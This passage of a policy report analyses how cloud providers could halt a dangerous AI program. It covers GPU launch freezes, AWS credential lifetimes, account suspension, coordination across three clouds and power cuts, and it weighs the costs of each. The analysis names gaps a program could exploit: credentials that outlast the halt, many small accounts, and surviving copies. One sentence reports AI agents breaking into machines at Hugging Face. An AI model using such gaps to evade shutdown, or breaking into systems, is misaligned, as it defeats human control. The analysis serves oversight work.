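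| Illustration, with launches blocked | At the Llama 3 rate | At the rate of the smaller jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Time each spare server lasts a job on 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | About 30 minutes |
| Time 137 spare servers last that job | Nearly 18 days | Almost 3 days |
| Time a fleet of 1,000 servers takes to lose a tenth | About 4 weeks | Between 4 and 5 days |

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) mentions a ByteDance run on more than 10,000 GPUs that recovered from more than 100 failures over several weeks. If it lasted about a month, its failure rate was close to that of the Llama 3 run. But even the faster of the two rates is too slow for an emergency. A launch freeze would stop only one kind of workload within hours, a very large training run with no spares, and the owner of such a run could presumably be asked to stop it.

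### How long credentials last

Withholding new credentials has a more definite timetable, since each one carries an expiry time. AWS's documentation gives these limits:

| Temporary credential | Shortest | Default | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a role | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| For a role reached through another role | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| For an IAM user's session | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours |
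| For the root user's session | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |

The root and user figures come from AWS's comparison of credentials, and the role limits come from AWS's *Methods to assume a role*. An administrator can set the maximum for a role from one to 12 hours, but AWS notes that this setting does not apply to the credentials it supplies to roles on EC2 servers.

With the one-hour default, all software using a role would lose its access within an hour of the last renewal. At the 12-hour maximum, only about a twelfth of it would lose access in the first hour if renewals were evenly spread. Permission changes are much quicker because nothing has to expire first.

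How long software keeps its access also depends on where the interruption happens. If AWS's other regions lost contact with IAM in Virginia, they could renew a role credential at the end of the promised 24 hours, and it could last another 12. Some software might therefore keep its access for 36 hours or more.

Expiry can also do lasting damage, as the Redshift databases showed in October 2025.

### One known account

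A provider's task is easiest when investigators know which account is running the dangerous program. The provider can suspend that account, and Railway's experience suggests that the machines stop within minutes. There is no better option in the other five rows of the table. The broad measures would stop the computation more slowly and hurt customers who had nothing to do with it.

The workload's owner may be able to act more precisely than the cloud provider. OpenAI stopped a single test before it stopped whole models in July 2026. Suspension by the provider makes more sense when the owner refuses to act, cannot be reached or has lost control of the account.

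An account can also contain many workloads. If a dangerous program had been one of the applications on Railway, suspending Railway's Google account to stop it would have cut off 3 million users. The suspension might also have failed, because an application on Railway's own machines would have kept running. Google would have done better to ask Railway to stop the application.

Whoever orders the suspension should also know what will happen to the data. Google's deletion of UniSuper's machines and its suspension of Railway each stopped the customer's work, but Railway's disks survived. Investigators would want the disks as evidence, and an innocent customer would want them back.

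### Unknown accounts at one provider

The case is harder when investigators have good evidence that a program is running somewhere in one provider's cloud but can't tell which accounts it is using. A broad halt is most tempting then, because the provider can't identify a particular customer to refuse service to.

Stopping a shared service would still be a poor substitute for finding the accounts that run the model. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 5,000 rent enough GPUs to run the model, and investigators can narrow these to 50. Suspending all 50 would harm at most 49 innocent customers. Stopping a service that everyone shares would harm almost a million, and the model might keep running anyway.

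Narrowing the list may be difficult, as Microsoft's review of Unit 8200 showed. A program spread across many small accounts would be especially hard to tell from ordinary business.

A temporary freeze on launching GPU servers might help while the search goes on. It would keep the program from renting more machines but would not stop it. By the estimates above, during a one-day freeze a fleet of 1,000 servers would lose about four, and a training job the size of Llama 3 would use up about eight spares. Most customers could tolerate that, and the provider could lift the freeze without rebuilding anything.

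The freeze would do more harm to a customer who needed new machines that day. If a freeze had been in place during the cooling failure of May 2026, AWS could not have told customers to launch replacements in other zones. The freeze would also not affect machines that the program had broken into, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. AWS launches servers separately in each region and would have to apply the freeze in each one, so the freeze would not depend on a halt point.

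### Several providers, or a laboratory's own data centers

None of the outages in 2021, 2025 or 2026 stopped machines that were running at AWS, Google and Microsoft at the same time. Some failures spread from one company to another, as happened at Cloudflare and Railway, but these cut off services and users.

Officials trying to halt a program running on three clouds would therefore need all three companies to act. If each company had a 90 percent chance of finding and stopping the copies on its cloud within an hour, independently of the others, the chance that all three would succeed would be about 73 percent. One surviving copy might be enough to restart the others. The companies would also have to quickly share what they knew, including customer names, which they normally keep confidential.

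A laboratory that trains models in its own data centers is even harder to halt this way, because a cloud provider cannot suspend machines that belong to somebody else. The laboratory may rent some cloud services, such as a login system or a user-facing front end, and losing them could interrupt its business. To halt the training itself, officials would need the laboratory's cooperation or a legal order addressed to it, which is the approach of the AI Kill Switch Act.

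Cutting the electricity would stop the machines, but this too requires care. Meta reports that when a whole training job starts or shuts down, a data center's power use can change almost instantly by tens of megawatts, which pushes the grid toward its limits. Grid operators would want warning before anyone cut power to several such sites in the same minute.

### What a broad halt would cost

Haranas cites a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, a research firm, in which 57 percent of operators said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000. Haranas also cites New Relic, which puts the average cost of a high-impact outage at $1.85 million an hour, though New Relic sells monitoring software and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

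New Relic's rate of $1.85 million an hour gives a rough idea of what the October 2025 outage cost. At that rate, a company would have lost about $5.3 million in the almost three hours that DynamoDB was unreachable, and about $27 million over the whole fourteen and a half hours. A thousand companies with the smaller loss would together have lost $5.3 billion. That figure is not an estimate of the actual damage, because many customers were affected for only part of the time and some hardly at all, but it is of the same order as the $7 billion that the Anderson Economic Group estimated for Microsoft's outage in November 2026.

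A deliberate halt could cost less if the provider announced it beforehand, or more if it lasted longer. These sums also leave out harm without a market price, such as the operations that British hospitals canceled in November. Officials might accept all of this to stop a program that threatened many lives, but they would find the halt hard to justify if the program could keep running on machines the halt did not affect.

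Suspending one account costs far less, but a mistaken suspension can still lose the provider business. After the outage in May 2026, Railway decided to keep Google Cloud only as a backup, and one of Railway's customers made an emergency move to Azure. If providers suspended accounts often or carelessly, more customers would spread their work over several providers, and each provider could stop less of it.
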